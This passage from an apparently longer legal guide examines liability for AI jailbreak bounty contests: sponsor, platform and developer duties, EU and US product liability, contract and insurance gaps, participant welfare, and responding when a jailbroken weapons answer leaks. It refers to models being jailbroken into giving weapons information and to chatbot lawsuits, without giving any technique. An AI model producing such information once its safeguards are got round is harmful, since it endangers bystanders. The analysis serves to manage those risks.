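Among the companies involved, a platform that only forwarded submissions and payments has the best defence. A platform that designed the tasks, ran an unprotected model and graded the answers could owe the same duty of care as the sponsor. If it also kept the jailbreak and resold it to customers, it would be responsible for the security of those copies.

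Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act stops people from suing websites as the publisher of content that someone else provided. It may protect a platform if a participant posts a model's answer in the contest's public chat. It probably gives much less protection against a claim over the answer itself, because the model generated that text at the request of the companies running the contest. The Supreme Court has left the limits of section 230 open, and Congress wrote the law in 1996, before chatbots like these existed.

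When several parties are at fault, how much each must pay depends partly on the state's rule for dividing damages. Suppose a jury awards the bystander $10 million and assigns 90% of the fault to the winner and 10% to the sponsor. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the sponsor owes $1 million. In a state with joint and several liability, the bystander can collect all $10 million from the sponsor, which can then try to recover $9 million from the winner. States also differ on whether a jury may assign fault to an unidentified person.

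### The developer and product liability

If the sponsor did not develop the model, the bystander may also sue the developer. Strict product liability is attractive to victims because they must prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that anyone was careless.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left the status of software in dispute. Only individuals can claim compensation under the new directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or loss of private data. If a paid participant locked a clinic's computers with malware, the clinic would have to sue on another legal basis.

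Several of the directive's rules could help a victim of a jailbreak. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable uses. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party contributed to the harm, and the directive's preamble applies this rule to people who exploit a cybersecurity weakness. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply safety updates that were within its control. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, so the victim might obtain old bounty reports and use them to show how long the developer had known of the flaw.

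The developer's best answer is that information is not a product, as the preamble states. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the author had meant minutes. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could make the same argument about a chemical recipe. The bystander would reply that the defect lay in the safeguards, which are software. The bystander's argument seems better, but no court has yet tested it under the new rules.

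Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a sponsor that only tests another company's model isn't its manufacturer. It could become one if it substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control, for example by removing the safeguards, and then makes it available to participants. Testing an unreleased model may not avoid the directive, which also covers products that a company first puts into service in the EU without selling them. The United Kingdom has not adopted the directive and still uses a law based on the 1985 version.

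American law has no equivalent national statute. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that tort law applies to software by default, because no statute exempts it. It is harder to determine whether a model is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom encyclopedia after readers who relied on it became critically ill. In 2025, by contrast, the Florida judge in the Character Technologies case allowed product claims over the design of the company's app to continue.

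Current cases may clarify who is liable. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that ChatGPT was a defective product because it didn't challenge the shooter or direct her to real-world help, according to Michigan Public (2026). In April, a federal judge allowed claims against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself to proceed alongside related state lawsuits (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The judge did not decide who was at fault. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and filed what Rinkerman (2026) calls the first lawsuit by a US state against the company.

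In many states, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes that manufacturers are generally not responsible for misuse they could not reasonably foresee. That limit won't help developers much with jailbreaks, which they expect and pay people to find. If a developer adds a classifier to block a jailbreak found through a bounty, that classifier may count as the alternative design, and an injured bystander can ask why the developer didn't add it earlier.

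Legislators are considering clearer rules. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would do the same for the most advanced AI models and name the developer as the manufacturer, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. This bill would also let courts hold several companies jointly liable and consider the quality of testing before release when deciding whether a model is defective, so a well-run bounty might count in a developer's favour. California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute foreseeability and causation.

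### Why contracts give little protection

Contest terms usually include warranties, which are promises participants make about their entries. Gray Swan's cover copyright, confidential information and conflicts with an employer, but not later misuse of what the model wrote. A sponsor could add a warranty against misuse and an indemnity, a promise to cover the sponsor's losses if someone sues. Both are nearly worthless if the sponsor can't find the participant or the participant has no money. If the bystander wins $10 million in court and the participant has only $5,000, the sponsor would still have to pay almost all of it.

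Gray Swan's terms also say that the company is not liable "to entrants" for damages connected with the contest. This clause may stop a participant from suing, but it does not bind an injured bystander, who never agreed to it. Clauses about where to sue have the same limit. AIcrowd's *HackAPrompt 2023 Challenge Rules* (2023) sent all disputes to arbitration in Maryland, which could not bind a victim in Germany.

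A sponsor may have to defend itself wherever the harm occurs. OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear the Tumbler Ridge claims, because the shooting and most of the evidence are there (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A sponsor with participants from 30 countries can't predict which country's law will apply.

Indemnities work better between companies, because a customer with a name and assets can honour them. Gray Swan's separate agreement for business customers requires the customer to cover certain third-party claims, including those based on the customer's negligence. In most cases, it limits Gray Swan's own liability to $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is more. The sponsor and platform should agree on similar terms before the contest, although the Future of Life Institute's bill would void contracts that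 shift a frontier developer's liability to another business.

### What insurance may not cover

A sponsor shouldn't assume that its existing insurance covers a weapons contest. The table shows typical US policies, whose wording varies.

| Policy | What it may pay for | Likely gap for a bounty |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury and property damage from an accident | Generative AI, pollution, or harm the company expected |
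| Technology errors and omissions | Clients' financial losses from a faulty service | Bodily injury |
| Cyber | Claims and costs after a data breach | Injury from a weapon |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against managers over their decisions | Bodily injury and proven fraud |

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Terrorism cover may exclude chemical and biological attacks. The sponsor should tell its insurer in writing about the programme, including that participants are pseudonymous and that some tasks seek weapons information. An insurer that learns this only after an attack may try to cancel the policy. An insurer that pays a claim can normally seek to recover the money from the person who caused the harm, so it may require the sponsor to check participants' identities.

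### Duties to the participants

Sponsors can also injure the people who enter. Someone testing a model for violent or sexual content may read hundreds of disturbing answers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by content moderators who said their work had caused post-traumatic stress and other conditions. Most contest entrants face less risk than moderators, who do such work full time, but entrants get no training or workplace counselling.

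The HackAPrompt rules warned in 2023 that the model might generate "unexpected and potentially offensive text", and said that people took part at their own risk. That is a reasonable start for a contest with mild content. For worse material, a sponsor should also let participants choose their categories, blur images by default and allow breaks without loss of points, and should protect the staff who judge entries in the same way. The rules also disclaimed liability for the organiser's own negligence, a disclaimer that a court might not always enforce. UK law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

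Minors need firmer rules. Gray Swan admits only adults, but the 2023 HackAPrompt rules state no age limit. In most US states, people under 18 can cancel their contracts, so a 16-year-old might not be bound by the disclaimer or the duty to keep a weapons answer secret. An age tick-box is weak protection on a hazardous task, so the identity check should exclude minors. A sponsor that wants to include teenagers can offer them the task involving planted customer records, with a parent's consent.

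Participants who win nothing also work unpaid. If the 388 losing registrants in the example programme spent ten hours each, the sponsor would receive 3,880 hours of free testing. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that work would cost $28,130. Participants enter voluntarily, much as architects enter design competitions, and many value the practice or reputation. But the sponsor also learns from failed attempts, and participants may not know how unlikely they are to win.

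Unpaid entrants are probably not employees, since they don't have to work and aren't promised wages. They are more likely to count as employees if a sponsor sets hours, assigns tasks and relies on the same people month after month. US employees cannot waive the federal minimum wage, so a clause calling everyone a contestant wouldn't settle a wage claim. A sponsor can be fairer to participants who lose by publishing the odds from past rounds and paying small amounts for useful partial findings.

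### Responding to suspected misuse

Suppose a security researcher tells the sponsor that someone is selling a model's answer about weapons that looks like one from the contest. If anyone seems to be in immediate danger, the sponsor should call the police first. Otherwise it should start by preserving the evidence. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant records, even if its terms promised deletion. The sponsor should save account details, logs, payments and staff messages, and keep the dangerous answers where only a few named people can open them.

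Those records may become public. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She rejected OpenAI's request to seal all of them, but she withheld passages with advice on making weapons and explosives. A sponsor should ask a court to seal the hazardous text, and should expect its own emails about the contest to become public.

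Next, the sponsor should suspend the suspected account, cancel its access keys and withhold any unpaid prize. It should also look for linked accounts, since the Tumbler Ridge shooter returned under a second one. The suspension is a precaution and not a finding of guilt, so the participant should keep the right to appeal.

Third, the developer should block the jailbreak, test close variants and check whether the same method works on its other models. US federal courts generally don't let a victim use repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, so fear of a lawsuit is a poor reason to delay. That rule doesn't protect a developer that knew of the flaw before the injury and did nothing.

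The sponsor then has to decide who else to tell. It should tell other developers about a jailbreak that works on their models, and its insurer about any likely claim. In Europe, a leak of personal data may have to be reported within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An injury to one bystander would probably not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident.

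The Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of users' messages, and US companies sometimes worry that it prevents them from going to the police. But the Act lets providers disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. In the Tumbler Ridge ruling, the judge also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

The sponsor may also want to know who is behind the username. In the example, the platform has the winner's name and can give it to the police or to a court that orders disclosure. If the suspect is a registrant who never passed an identity check, the sponsor or the bystander can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order an internet provider to identify the account holder. In cases about anonymous speech, many US courts follow *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001) and first require the plaintiff to try to notify the person and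 to present evidence supporting the claim. English courts can make a similar order against someone who is mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, if disclosure is necessary and proportionate.

Even a court order to identify a participant may lead only to a VPN company that keeps no logs, or to a household of five people. A genuine passport may belong to someone who sold their account. The sponsor should not publish a suspect's name or ask other participants to investigate, because a mistake could expose an innocent person to threats and the sponsor to a defamation claim.
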